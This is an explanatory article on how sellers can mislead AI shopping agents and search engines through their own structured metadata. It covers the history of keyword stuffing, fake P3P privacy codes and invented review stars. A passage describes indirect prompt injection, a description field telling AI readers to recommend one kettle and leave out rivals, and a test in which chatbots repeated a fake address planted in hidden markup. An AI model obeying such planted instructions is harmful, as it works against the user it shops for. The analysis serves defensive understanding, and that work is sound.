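# Self-declared website metadata as a way to mislead AI agents that browse and buy

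## What self-declared metadata is and how it can mislead

Self-declared metadata is machine-readable information that a publisher or seller provides about its own page, product or business. Many web pages have it in addition to the publisher's on-screen description of the same thing. It is stored in the page's code or in a separate file, in a form that lets a program find the price or star rating without interpreting the layout. Search engines have read such metadata since the 1990s, and AI systems that shop on a person's behalf now read it too, though often neither can check it.

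Take an imaginary online shop with an imaginary kettle. A visitor sees a photograph, the name, a price of £49.00, the words "In stock", a line calling the kettle best in class, and a row of gold stars with "4.8 from 2,310 reviews" beside it. The page's code also contains the following block, which the visitor does not see (the opening line, which points to the vocabulary, is missing here for brevity):

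```json
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Brackwater 1.7-litre kettle",
  "description": "Best-in-class 3,000-watt kettle, steel body",
  "gtin": "09506000134352",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "49.00",
    "priceCurrency": "GBP",
    "availability": "InStock"
  },
  "aggregateRating": {
    "@type": "AggregateRating",
    "ratingValue": 4.8,
    "ratingCount": 2310
  }
}
```

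The block matches the screen, so nothing looks wrong. But the fields differ in what makes them true. The shop sets the price, so it can make the figure true by charging it. The rating describes what 2,310 other people thought, which the shop cannot decide. If the shop collects its own reviews, only the shop can vouch for the 4.8 and the 2,310. A visitor could count the reviews on the page, if the shop shows them all, and still not know whether buyers wrote them.

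### The vocabulary, the formats and the readers

The kettle block is structured data, which Google defines as a standardised format for giving information about a page and classifying its content. The field names come from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that Bing, Google and Yahoo launched in 2011 and Yandex later joined. Schema.org defines *aggregateRating* as the overall rating of an item, based on a collection of reviews or ratings, but doesn't specify who collects them.

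The block above is written in JSON-LD, a format that keeps metadata in a piece of code separate from the text on the screen. This makes it easy to maintain. Google's *Set up structured data for Merchant Center* notes that a shop can add JSON-LD without changing any visual element of its site, but warns that the shop must then keep the code consistent with the visible text. Microdata instead attaches labels to the visible words themselves, so a person and a program read the same "4.8".

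Microdata is mostly safer, but it also lets publishers add values that visitors can't see. *Getting started with schema.org using Microdata* shows how to do this when a fact appears on a page only as a picture. Next to an image of four stars, for example, the publisher adds an invisible element with the value 4. The guide advises using this technique sparingly, but nothing in the format ensures that the number matches the picture.

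Meta tags are simpler. They are short statements in the head of a page, such as a description or a list of keywords. A product feed is a file of product records, separate from the page, that a seller sends directly to a search engine or an AI company. OpenAI's *Feed Reference* specifies one row per purchasable item. The required fields include a title, description, price and stock status, and the optional ones include a star rating and review count.

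A rich result is a search listing that shows extra details, often from structured data. Google's *Introduction to Product structured data* lists price, availability, ratings, shipping and returns among these details. A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, compares or buys products on a user's behalf. For example, OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* describes how ChatGPT acts as the customer's agent, collecting the delivery and payment details and passing the order to the shop.

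Structured data is now common on the web. Brinkmann (2025) reported it on 51.25% of the 2.4 billion pages in an October 2024 crawl. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of structured data formats for websites* (2026) put JSON-LD on 52.9% of websites and microdata on 22.8% in February 2026. Google also provides monthly counts of how many domains use each schema.org term (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). All of these figures measure use, so they count a shop with invented ratings the same way as an honest one.

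### Why honest publishers bother

The simplest reason for a site to declare metadata is that ordinary page text can be ambiguous. A program may not be able to tell whether "04/01/11" is a day in January or April, which year it refers to, or whether "Available today!" means that the item is in stock. Metadata can give the date in a fixed order and the availability as "InStock", so the program no longer has to guess.

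The other reason for using self-declared metadata is that it saves work. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, write that services such as price comparison once needed a custom extractor for each site, which broke whenever the site changed its layout. Search engines then offered their own vocabularies, but these disagreed with each other, and most webmasters added no markup. Schema.org was created to fix this, and its designers deliberately made publishing easy and put more of the burden on whoever reads the data. Guha and colleagues meant the burden of parsing the data and working out when two sites mean the same thing, but the reader is also left to check whether a value is true, which is much harder.

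AI agents seem to benefit too. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of one shop with identical products, prices and stock. The plain version kept its product data inside the page's scripts. The "agent-ready" version also exposed the data as JSON-LD and separate files, labelled its buttons more explicitly, and added evidence pages and dates. Three browser agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions. They fully succeeded in 134 of 150 runs (89.3%) on the agent-ready shop and 74 of 150 (49.3%) on the plain one. They averaged 6.49 steps on the agent-ready shop and 9.31 on the plain one.

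That result cannot be attributed to JSON-LD alone, because several things changed at once, and newer models may handle the plain shop better. Both versions of the shop gave accurate information, so the experiment measured how much clear data helps an agent when the data is right. The same clarity would probably help an agent find and repeat a wrong value, and the evidence pages were not an independent check because they also came from the shop.

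Publishers also have a financial incentive to use the markup. According to a Nestlé figure cited by Google, the company's pages that appeared as rich results had a click-through rate 82% higher than its other pages. The two groups of pages may have differed in other ways, so the figure is weak evidence of the markup's own effect. It does show why publishers, honest or dishonest, would want the stars.

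### A publisher who breaks into nothing

The attacker here is that other kind of publisher, which controls only its own pages and feeds. It steals no passwords, alters no competitor's site and has no access to the search engine or the AI model. It fills in fields it is entitled to fill in, and if a machine acts on what it wrote, it gains a better-looking listing, a place on an agent's shortlist or a sale. A hacker who edits somebody else's page is a different problem. A seller who pays people to post reviews on a marketplace is also outside this subject, because the marketplace compiles the rating and the seller corrupts it from outside.

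The kettle shop's whole attack may be to type an average rating of 4.8 when the true average is 3.9. Google's *General structured data guidelines* ban fake reviews and misleading markup, and a page that violates them can lose its rich results. But Google describes its quality rules as "not easily testable using an automated tool". Its testing tools catch most technical errors, such as a missing bracket, but a false rating in correctly formatted markup is not a technical error.

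### False claims, mismatches and hidden instructions

Three different things can go wrong on the kettle page, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

A false claim is an untrue value in a field. Suppose the shop has 41 reviews averaging 3.9, but lists 2,310 reviews averaging 4.8, both in the metadata block and beside the gold stars. The page gives every reader, human or machine, the same false numbers, without any instructions or tricks of presentation.

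A mismatch is a difference between the hidden metadata block and the visible page. For example, the page shows £49.00 and the block has 39.00, or the block has a rating and the page shows no stars. This can be deliberate, to look cheap to machines while charging people the full price. It can just as well be an accident, when someone changes the price on the page but the code that generates the block still uses the old one.

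Google requires that structured data contain only what visitors can also see on the page. For ratings, Google's *Review snippet (Review, AggregateRating) structured data* requires that users be able to see the aggregate rating. This rule covers only whether the markup matches the page, so a shop breaks it by putting a true fact only in its markup but can comply while displaying a false rating in both places. A separate rule bans fake reviews, and it is harder to enforce.

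AI systems can repeat a fact that appears only in a page's hidden metadata, so a mismatch with the visible page can reach the user. In one small test, described in *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, the search marketer Williams-Cook put a nonsense address for a fake company into a hidden and deliberately invalid JSON-LD block. When he asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the address, both gave it without objecting.

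Feeds raise the same problem, since a feed row doesn't come with a visible page to compare it against. A program has to fetch the product page to make the comparison. Two parts of one row can also conflict. In OpenAI's format, a link to the shop's returns policy does not override the separate field for whether the shop accepts returns. A shop could set that field to true and link to a page that says it refuses returns.

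A hidden instruction is text in a page that tries to make an AI system do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. On the kettle page, it might be a sentence in the description field telling any AI reader to recommend this kettle and leave out the others. This is possible because the field can hold any text. Even a name field can hold something other than a name, so Google explains that "50% off until Saturday" is not a valid name for a reviewer.

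The distinction between a hidden instruction and a false claim matters a great deal for defence. A hidden instruction competes with the user's request, while a false claim corrupts the evidence the agent uses to fulfil it. An agent that refused every order it found on a web page could still compare all the kettles as asked and choose the wrong one because of the false 4.8 rating.

### Who could check each field, and when

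The attester of a claim is whoever vouches for it. The seller attests to self-declared metadata by default, but a marketplace, registry, laboratory or buyer could attest to some fields instead. The kettle's fields sort roughly as follows.

| Field | Who could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The buyer or the agent | At checkout, before payment |
| Stock | The shop's order system, then the buyer | At order, and finally on delivery |
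| Capacity, wattage, product number | The maker, a registry or a laboratory | Before purchase, if someone looks |
| Returns | The buyer | After purchase |
| Rating and review count | Whoever holds the reviews | At any time, but only with the records |
| "Best in class" | Nobody | Never |

Price is the easiest claim to check. In the process OpenAI describes, the shop has to return a full list of totals before the user confirms the order, and the payment request carries a maximum chargeable amount. The seller supplies these totals too, but they are what it will actually charge. An agent that picked the kettle at £39 finds out at this point that it costs £49. The false price still benefits the shop if the agent carries on because the kettle is already in the basket, instead of going back to compare again.

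Stock is similar, in that the shop can answer an order with an out-of-stock error. But a dishonest shop could also take the order and send nothing for three weeks, so the buyer can't be sure the item was in stock until it arrives.

Product specifications can be checked against sources outside the shop. If the maker lists the kettle at 1.5 litres, a seller's figure of 1.7 can be questioned. The GTIN, the trade item number that goes with a barcode, helps because a program can use it to look for the same product elsewhere. A GTIN's last digit also serves as a built-in test of the number. The kettle's GTIN is the sample number from OpenAI's reference, 09506000134352. Multiplying the digits before the final 2 alternately by 3 and by 1, starting from the right, gives results that add up to 78. The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so 2 is correct. This test catches typing errors,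 but it cannot show that the box contains the product with that number, and anyone can compute a valid last digit for a number they made up.

Agreement between the page and the feed shows only that the seller is consistent, because the seller supplies both. Google recommends providing both, partly because this helps it "understand and verify" the data. Comparing them can expose a stale price or a mistake.

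Ratings are especially hard to verify. OpenAI's discovery feed takes the average rating and the number of reviews but not the reviews themselves, so the recipient cannot recalculate the 4.8 or check whether the 2,310 reviewers exist. A marketplace that links each review to an order could do both for the reviews it holds. When a shop collects its own reviews, the only records are held by the shop, which profits from the rating. How much a buyer should discount such a rating is partly a calculation that depends on how often sellers lie.

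The shop calls the kettle "best in class" without defining the class or saying what the kettle is best at. No laboratory could test that claim until the shop did both, so there is no record to ask for.

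## Keyword tags and privacy tags that nobody checked, 1995 to 2010

The first self-declared metadata that publishers abused on a large scale was the meta keywords tag, a line in a page's code that lists words describing the page. Browsers do not display it. If the kettle shop had been online in 1996, it might have written this:

```html
<meta name="keywords" content="kettle, electric kettle, steel kettle">
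```

### Keyword stuffing

A search engine that supported the keywords tag added the words a shop listed there to the ones it found in the page's visible text. A search for "steel kettle" could then bring up the page even if the phrase didn't appear in that text. But the shop could also list "kettle" fifty times to look more relevant, or add "lottery results" or the name of a rival brand.

Site owners could easily add extra words to the keywords tag without putting off customers, because only machines read it. A page that repeated "kettle" fifty times in its visible text would have looked ridiculous. In 1998, Google's founders, Brin and Page, wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that metadata efforts had "largely failed with web search engines" because people abused any text that users did not see.

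The search journalist Danny Sullivan gave the tag's history in ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*, which dates from October 2002:

| Search engine | Began reading the tag | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Infoseek | Early 1996 | 2000, when it closed |
| AltaVista | Early 1996 | July 2002 |
| Inktomi | Mid-1996 | Still reading it in October 2002 |
| Lycos | Mid-1997 | 1998 |
| Excite, WebCrawler, Northern Light | Never | |
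| Google, FAST | Never | |

AltaVista's director of internet search told Sullivan that repetition and spam had made the keywords tag "an unreliable indication of site content and quality". Inktomi replied that the tag was one of many factors in its ranking and had never been given much weight, but that it would keep using the tag as long as it helped.

Yahoo continued to read the tag after Inktomi. In October 2009 one of its directors told a conference that the company had stopped months earlier, as Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009) reported. People then set up test pages that showed Yahoo still used the tag, and the company issued a correction, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo's Senior Director of Search Got It Wrong* (2009). Yahoo now gave the tag the lowest weight of any signal. Repeating a word from the page in the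 tag added nothing, but a word that appeared only in the tag could still bring up the page if no other signal was present. Stuffing the tag could therefore no longer lift a page above one that had the word in its text.

Google went further and ignored the tag completely. On 21 September, Google (2009) publicly explained that it did so because publishers had often filled the tag with irrelevant words, which visitors never saw. In its example, a site owner named Alice discovers that her rival Bob has put her company's name in his keywords tag. Google said she need not worry, because the tag had no effect on its web ranking.

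Search engines lost little by ignoring the tag, because an honest list of keywords, unlike a price, mostly repeats what is already on the page. Google did sell businesses a separate search product that could match meta tags. People within a company usually have little to gain from misleading each other's searches, which may be why the tags were still useful there.

### Doctorow's seven objections

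In *Metacrap*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2001) had already made a general case against self-declared metadata. He imagined washing-machine suppliers agreeing on a standard set of fields, such as capacity, energy consumption and price. Each supplier would publish its stock in this form, and a buyer could enter some requirements and search all the suppliers at once. This is close to what a shopping agent does today. Doctorow called exhaustive, reliable metadata "a pipe-dream" and gave seven reasons.

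Sellers compete for attention and money, so they will publish false metadata if it benefits them. Doctorow pointed out that an AltaVista search for almost any common term would often return a pornography link in the first ten results. The history of the keywords tag supports this objection to self-declared metadata, and so does Google's later need to penalize false markup.

Doctorow also objected that people are too lazy to fill in metadata. He predicted that out of ten random songs from the file-sharing service Napster, at least one would have no title or artist, even though the software could fill these in at the click of a button. The wide use of schema.org counts against this objection. Doctorow was thinking of people filling in fields by hand, but shop software can now generate the whole block of markup from a product database, and rich results give shops a reason to use it.

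Doctorow's next objection, "people are stupid", was about carelessness. He found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", even though the misspelling hid them from buyers and lowered their selling price. Automation only partly solves this, because software copies typing errors into the metadata along with correct values.

People also misjudge themselves. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log what they watched, the logs were full of *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*, but boxes attached to the televisions recorded much less respectable viewing. How much this matters depends on the metadata field. A seller may wrongly believe that its kettle is best in class, but it is unlikely to be mistaken about the price.

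The other three objections concern the vocabulary. Doctorow argued that no set of categories is neutral. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would put energy consumption first, while a maker of flashy ones would start with colour. He added that any agreed measure favours the products that score well on it, as clock speed favoured Intel's chips over Motorola's. Finally, reasonable people describe the same thing in different ways, so forcing them to use one vocabulary loses something.

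Doctorow concluded that competitors would not easily agree on common terms. Schema.org is a partial counterexample, because Bing, Google and Yahoo were rivals when they launched it. But they wanted to read the metadata, while the washing-machine makers in Doctorow's example wanted to make their own products look good. His point about measures still seems right. If the standard fields include a star rating but not how long a kettle lasts, a seller may gain more by raising the rating than by improving the kettle.

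### Links as evidence from other people

Doctorow still thought metadata could be useful. He considered information that a machine gathers by observation far more reliable than anything people write in order to be found, and his main example was Google's use of links. A link to the kettle page from someone else's site is slight evidence that another person thought the page worth visiting, and the kettle shop cannot create that evidence just by editing its own page.

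Brin and Page turned links into a score called PageRank. A page A, which pages T1 to Tn link to, has the score

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here C(T1) is the number of outgoing links on page T1, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. Suppose the only link to the kettle page comes from a consumer magazine's page with a score of 4 and eight outgoing links. The kettle page then scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 4/8 = 0.575.

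The shop can also cheat the formula, because a page with no incoming links still scores 0.15. If the shop puts up 100 worthless pages, each with a single link to the kettle page, and the search engine indexes them all, they add 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.75 to the kettle page's score, as much as 30 links like the magazine's.

Brin and Page described a variation that would block this trick. The engine can give the starting score of 0.15 only to one page or a chosen group of pages. The shop's 100 worthless pages then score zero and have no score to pass on. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". But a cheat can still get a link from a page that already has a good score, by buying the link or planting it.

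Google also used the words of a link as a description of the page it points to. Brin and Page argued that these words often describe a page more accurately than the page itself does. This let people attach words to pages they did not own. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (2007) examined "Google bombs", in which people linked to a page to raise its ranking for a phrase they chose.

Planted links became a nuisance on blogs, where anyone could post a comment containing one. In response, Google introduced a label, `rel="nofollow"`, that a blog's software could add to every link in its comments. In *Preventing comment spam* (2005), Google promised that links with this label would earn no credit in its rankings. MSN Search and Yahoo supported the plan. The makers of much of the popular blogging software, including WordPress and LiveJournal, did too, so most bloggers did not have to do anything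 themselves.

Nofollow is itself self-declared metadata, because the linking site supplies the label. It works well on blog comments, where a blogger has no reason to vouch for links that strangers post. But a site that sells a link is also selling the ranking credit that comes with it, and an honest label would make the link worth less to the buyer. Google (2019) therefore warned sites to mark paid links as "sponsored" or "nofollow" if they wanted to avoid action against them for link schemes. It added that no other mistake with these labels was a problem.

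People disagreed from the start about whether nofollow would stop comment spam. The day before Google's announcement, Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic but noted the developer Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of finding an unprotected site. Pilgrim was right, and in 2019 Google closed the comments on its own blog for webmasters, partly because so many were off-topic or spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) took this as proof that nofollow had failed, and its author reported spending about 20 minutes a day on comment spam.

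However, the amount of spam is not a good measure of what nofollow did for search. The label can remove a link's ranking credit even on a blog that is still full of spam. Spammers also have other reasons to post, such as getting clicks from readers.

In September 2019, Google stopped treating the label as binding and began treating all such labels as hints to weigh alongside other signals. It made the change because ignoring the links altogether had meant losing useful information, which could, for example, help expose patterns of unnatural linking.

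### P3P and Internet Explorer's cookie filter

The keywords tag affected only which pages a search engine listed, and a person still chose what to click. But Internet Explorer acted on websites' declarations for its users, so it is the closest precedent for a shopping agent that buys based on a seller's metadata.

The declarations were about cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one the person is visiting. An advertising company with adverts on many sites can use these cookies to track people across them.

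In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard for stating a website's privacy policy in machine-readable form. A site that used P3P had to publish a full policy and could also send a compact policy, a short string of codes, with each cookie. The code TEL, for instance, meant that the site used the data for telephone marketing, and NID meant that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor.

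Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used the compact policy to decide what to do with a cookie. Leon, Cranor and colleagues explain in *Token Attempt* (2010) that the browser looked only for combinations of codes that its settings treated as unacceptable. It didn't check for made-up, missing or contradictory codes. Most people never changed the default setting.

| What the site sent with the cookie | What Internet Explorer did |
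|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| Codes admitting that it used identifying data without offering a choice | Rejected the cookie |
| Codes describing acceptable practices, true or false | Accepted the cookie |
| A made-up code | Accepted the cookie |

An intrusive site could keep its cookies from being blocked by sending a meaningless compact policy instead of an honest one. Facebook's entire compact policy in 2009 was the made-up code HONK, and Amazon's in 2010 was AMZN.

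Leon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how common this was. One of them, Lorrie Cranor, had been on the steering group for P3P's specification, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). The team compiled a list of 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the records of a search engine that displayed P3P information, and the others came from lists of popular sites, advertising networks and sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. In August 2010 their program visited every address and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them.

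The researchers could not check by program whether a policy was true, so they looked for errors visible in the codes themselves. They found that 11,176 policies (33.7%) had at least one error. Required codes were missing from 6,402 policies, and 3,839 contained codes that did not exist. Some contradicted themselves, for example by declaring that the site contacted people for marketing but collected no contact details. Some policies had more than one kind of error. Internet Explorer's default filter would have let through about 98% of the faulty policies.

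The sample was not random, and six domains, all large hosts, accounted for almost 40% of the faulty policies. Counting by domain instead of by address lowers the error rate to 23.7%. Even among the 100 most-visited websites, 21 of the 48 that had compact policies had errors in them.

Some of the errors were clearly accidents, such as OPT for OTP, which supports Doctorow's point about carelessness. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and did not consider whether the codes were accurate. Many had copied their codes. Microsoft's support site recommended the string "CAO PSA OUR" to stop Internet Explorer from mistaking a site's own content for a third party's. The string is invalid because it lacks required codes, and it appeared 2,756 times in the sample.

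An even more popular string came from a blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's website, which promised that the string would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors that the team's program could detect. The researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it by hand. Half had no privacy policy that a person could find and read, and none of the written policies at the other half properly matched the codes. The 33.7% is a minimum, because the program counted false codes as correct if they were well formed.

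This also limits what a stricter browser could have achieved. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their errors if Internet Explorer rejected faulty policies, but warned that mistakes that are harder to detect might then become more common. For example, a site that had been sending AMZN could have switched to the O'Reilly string.

Of the 391 sites that had both a TRUSTe privacy seal and a compact policy, 134 (34.3%) had errors in the policy, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. The researchers inferred that TRUSTe was not reviewing the codes when it issued its seals. If so, the seal was no evidence that the codes were accurate, and the same holds for any field that an attester does not check.

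The law could have deterred false declarations. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding because it was a statement on which consumers could rely. But by 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had never taken action over a deceptive machine-readable policy, although it had done so over written ones. Leon and colleagues argued that users would not be able to rely on the codes unless regulators started to act.

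In November 2015, the study was an exhibit in a lawsuit over Facebook's tracking of internet users (Justia, *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*, 2015). Microsoft removed support for P3P in Windows 10, which came out that year, and the W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

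## Review stars and product data in search results, 2009 to 2026

In May 2009, while websites were sending Internet Explorer made-up privacy codes, Google began using publishers' metadata to make search listings more informative. It called the feature rich snippets and later renamed it rich results. Google's *Introducing Rich Snippets* (2009) explained that if a site added labels to the reviews on a page, Google might show stars in that page's listing. The first version covered only reviews and people.

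Search engineers told Search Engine Land at the launch that the labels did not affect a page's position in the results (*Google Search Now Supports Microformats and Adds “Rich Snippets” to Search Results*). But stars could still bring in visitors. Yahoo, which already had a similar feature, had reported up to 15% more clicks on its enhanced listings. Google said its experiments had found that people were more likely to click when they saw useful information from the page. Both companies wanted publishers to add the labels, so they may have overstated the benefit. A publisher could now type a number into its own page, and Google might show it in search results.

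Google expected some cheating, so it promised to monitor sites for abuse and "respond accordingly", and at first it added sites gradually to limit the risk. When it announced schema.org, Google (2011) was showing rich snippets more than ten times as often as two years earlier. Schema.org let publishers label their pages once for Google, Bing and Yahoo. By about 2015, Guha and colleagues found schema.org markup on 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion pages, up from 22% a year earlier. They estimated that at least 12 million sites used it, too many to check by hand.

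### Five ways to get undeserved stars

The simplest abuse is to invent a rating. In December 2011, site owners on the forum WebmasterWorld complained that competitors were inventing ratings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Fake Google Rich Snippets* (2011). One site owner said they had lost count of the methods. Complaints about rivals are weak evidence of how common the practice was, but a marketing agency soon showed how easy it was.

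Tinuiti's *Rich Snippets & Schema.org* describes a 2012 test in which the agency added review markup to its own site, which had no product reviews. It added a line at the bottom of a page giving something called "Engine Profiles" a rating of 5 out of 5, based on 18,449 reviews, and marked up the numbers with schema.org labels. Google's testing tool found nothing wrong. A day later, Google had revisited the page and was showing the stars in its results, though Bing and Yahoo were not. The test covered only one page on one site, but Google clearly hadn't needed evidence that any of the reviews existed.

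Tinuiti's test also relied on a second abuse, labelling content as the wrong type. The agency had first labelled itself an Organization, which was accurate. That markup also passed Google's tool, but stars appeared only when Tinuiti used the less accurate Product label. Google's guidelines give other examples of this abuse, such as a woodworking site that labels its instructions as recipes and a sports streaming site that labels its broadcasts as local events.

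Some wrong labels are honest mistakes. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said in 2017 that he often saw markup used on the wrong type of page, and that only some of it was accidental (reported by Search Engine Roundtable). Guha and colleagues noticed that most developers copy and edit examples instead of reading long specifications. Copying helps honest publishers get started, but it also spreads unsuitable labels, as it had spread faulty privacy codes.

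A third abuse is to put a rating in a page's code but not show it to visitors, or to show them a different one. In January 2014, someone asked on Google's help forum why their site ranked so badly. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2014), a Google employee replied that the site's review markup did not match what users saw, but that the site's overall quality was the more likely reason for its poor ranking.

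This is the abuse most like stuffing the keywords tag, because visitors to the page cannot see it. But when Tinuiti asked other search marketers about its test, Tom Critchlow of the agency Distilled pointed out that fake stars, unlike stuffed keywords, appear in the search results, where a rival can notice and report them.

Shops can also mislead people with genuine reviews. Suppose the kettle shop has an overall score of 4.8 from 2,310 customers, who were mostly rating its quick delivery, and puts that score on every product page. A searcher will take it as a rating of the kettle, although most of those customers may have bought toasters. Lubin and Far (2012), both Google employees, told shops that the reviews on a product page must be about that product, not the store.

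Tinuiti thought this abuse deserved less punishment than inventing reviews. It argued that stores work for years to earn good seller ratings, and that Google itself displayed those ratings in adverts that stores paid for. The complaint about double standards is reasonable, but the adverts present a seller rating as a rating of the seller, which the kettle page does not do.

The fifth abuse is for a business to review itself. A plumber might put favourable reviews on the firm's home page and label their average in the page's code as the firm's rating. Or the plumber might embed a widget, a piece of another company's code that displays reviews from that company's site. The widget makes the rating look independent, but the plumber can remove it if the reviews turn bad.

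### What visitors can see

In October 2012, more than three years after the launch, Lubin and Far introduced quality guidelines for rich snippets. Google would be more likely to use markup that was accurate, up to date and visible on the page, and more likely to ignore markup that was misleading. It could also disable all of a site's rich snippets. Google later made visibility a requirement. If a page's JSON-LD describes a performer, for example, the visible text must describe the same performer.

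The visible-match rule has two advantages. A program can compare the markup with the text, at least in simple cases, and a publisher that obeys the rule has to show its claims to customers, some of whom may know that they are false. But most of the abuses above do not break it:

| Abuse | How the kettle shop might do it | Does it break the visible-match rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rating | Shows and marks up 4.8 when the true average is 3.9 | No |
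| Wrong content type | Labels its "About us" page as a Product | No, if the text and values match |
| Rating only in the code | Marks up 4.8 and shows no rating | Yes |
| Store-wide score | Shows and marks up the store's score on the kettle page | No |
| Self-review | Shows and marks up reviews of the shop on its home page | No |

Google has separate rules against the other four, but it cannot enforce them just by comparing the markup with the page. Tinuiti's invented rating, for instance, was visible at the bottom of the page, though the agency doubted that anyone noticed it. Google now also requires that it be "immediately obvious" to users that a page with review markup has reviews (Google).

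Comparing the markup with the visible page can be complicated. A German shop may want to show its average rating as "4,4", with a comma, but Google needs a dot. In microdata, the shop can keep "4,4" on the screen and add an invisible "4.4" for programs. It could also put a false "4.9" there. A shop could also mark up only the best of the reviews it shows. Google therefore asks sites to mark up every review visible on the page, and calls leaving some out misleading.

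### Trusting some sites more than others

In October 2013, Matt Cutts, then Google's head of search spam, told a conference in Las Vegas about a reduction of about 15%, but accounts differ on what Google was reducing. Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Get Ready For 15% Reduction In Google Rich Snippets* (2013) applied the figure to both rich snippets and the Authorship feature. Barry Schwartz later wrote in *Google’s Latest Manual Action Penalty* that Google had dropped 15% of rich snippets. The notes in Bruce Clay's *Matt Cutts Keynote at #Pubcon Las Vegas 2013* give the figure only for Authorship.

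Authorship showed a writer's name, and often a photograph, beside a listing. It too depended on what publishers declared, through a label linking the page to a profile on Google+, Google's social network. In 2012 the search marketer Jon Cooper tested it with a month-old website and a two-week-old profile. He paid 60 to 70 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to follow the profile. Google showed the author details within about a week.

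Cutts confirmed in December 2013 that the Authorship reduction had happened, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Did The Authorship Reduction In Google Begin?* (2013). It is less clear whether Google also removed 15% of review stars. Bruce Clay's notes discuss those separately and more vaguely, saying that rich snippets might depend on a site's quality and that Google would trust them on reputable sites.

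This change was sensible because it took account of who was making the claim. An unknown site with 18,449 invented reviews would find it harder to get stars. But a reputable shop could still raise its rating from 3.9 to 4.8, and a new shop with honest reviews might get no stars. Cutts told the conference that showing less Authorship improved quality, but the notes contain no measurements and no information on whether the remaining review stars were more accurate.

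### Manual actions and a mild penalty

In February 2014, a site owner posted a notice from Google headed "Spammy structured markup". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sends Manual Actions For Rich Snippet Spam & Spammy Structured Markup* (2014) said it was the first such report its author had seen. In the notice, Google accused the site of manipulative behaviour such as marking up invisible, irrelevant or misleading content. This was a manual action, a penalty that Google applies after a person has reviewed a site.

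A human reviewer can catch things that a formatting test misses. Anyone looking at Tinuiti's page would have wondered how a marketing agency with no products had collected 18,449 product reviews. But a reviewer at Google can't see a shop's order records, so if the kettle shop makes up a plausible 4.8-star rating and a few dozen well-written reviews, the reviewer may have no way to tell.

Google also had to find the sites to review. It had a form for reporting fake rich snippets, and in December 2014 Mueller invited people to send him complicated cases directly (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller* (2014)). The invitation came in a discussion of testimonials, the customer praise that businesses select for their own sites. Mueller had said testimonials did not qualify for review stars, and people responded by reporting sites that used them. Critchlow had warned in 2012 that Google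 could not rely on reports for long because they would not scale.

On 30 June 2015, Mueller explained that the penalty affected only a site's rich snippets, which Google would switch off until it was confident they were trustworthy (Search Engine Roundtable (2015)). He reasoned that the snippets had never improved a site's ranking, so it would make little sense to lower the ranking of a site that abused them.

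This penalty gives some sites little reason to be honest. Suppose a shop's listing brings in 100 visitors a week without stars and 115 with them, based on the top of Yahoo's range. A shop with no genuine reviews can invent some and gain 15 visitors a week until Google catches it, when it goes back to 100. A shop that already has stars for a genuine 3.9 rating would risk losing those 15 visitors by cheating. The penalty therefore mainly deters shops that already have genuine stars, and does very little to deter a site like the one in Tinuiti's test.

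In November 2022, Danny Sullivan, who had chronicled the keywords tag as a journalist and now worked for Google, said that a structured data problem might count as part of a broader spam penalty that did affect ranking. He then clarified that a site caught spamming its markup may also be breaking other spam rules, and could lose its ranking for those violations. Google rewrote its guidelines to say that a structured data manual action does not affect ranking (Search Engine Roundtable).

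There is little evidence on how well manual actions worked. Neither the notice nor the guidelines give the number of sites Google has penalised or the share of fake ratings it finds. In 2017, Murat Yatagan, who had worked on fighting spam at Google, publicly criticised the company for not doing enough about false markup. He knew how the work was done, but his criticism was one person's opinion and doesn't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

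### No more stars for reviewing yourself

In September 2019, Google stopped showing stars for reviews of a business or organisation that it had put on its own site (Google, 2019). Google had previously tried to judge each rating, but the new rule depended on who controlled the reviews. It applied to schema.org's LocalBusiness and Organization types and all their subtypes. It also covered reviews shown through an embedded widget, because Google regarded embedding one as a way of controlling the reviews.

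The plumber would therefore lose the stars even if every review was genuine. A site that collected reviews of plumbers could keep its stars, because the reviews were of other people's businesses. Google also restricted review stars to 17 schema.org types and their subtypes, including books, films, recipes and products, because it thought stars on many other types of page added little for users.

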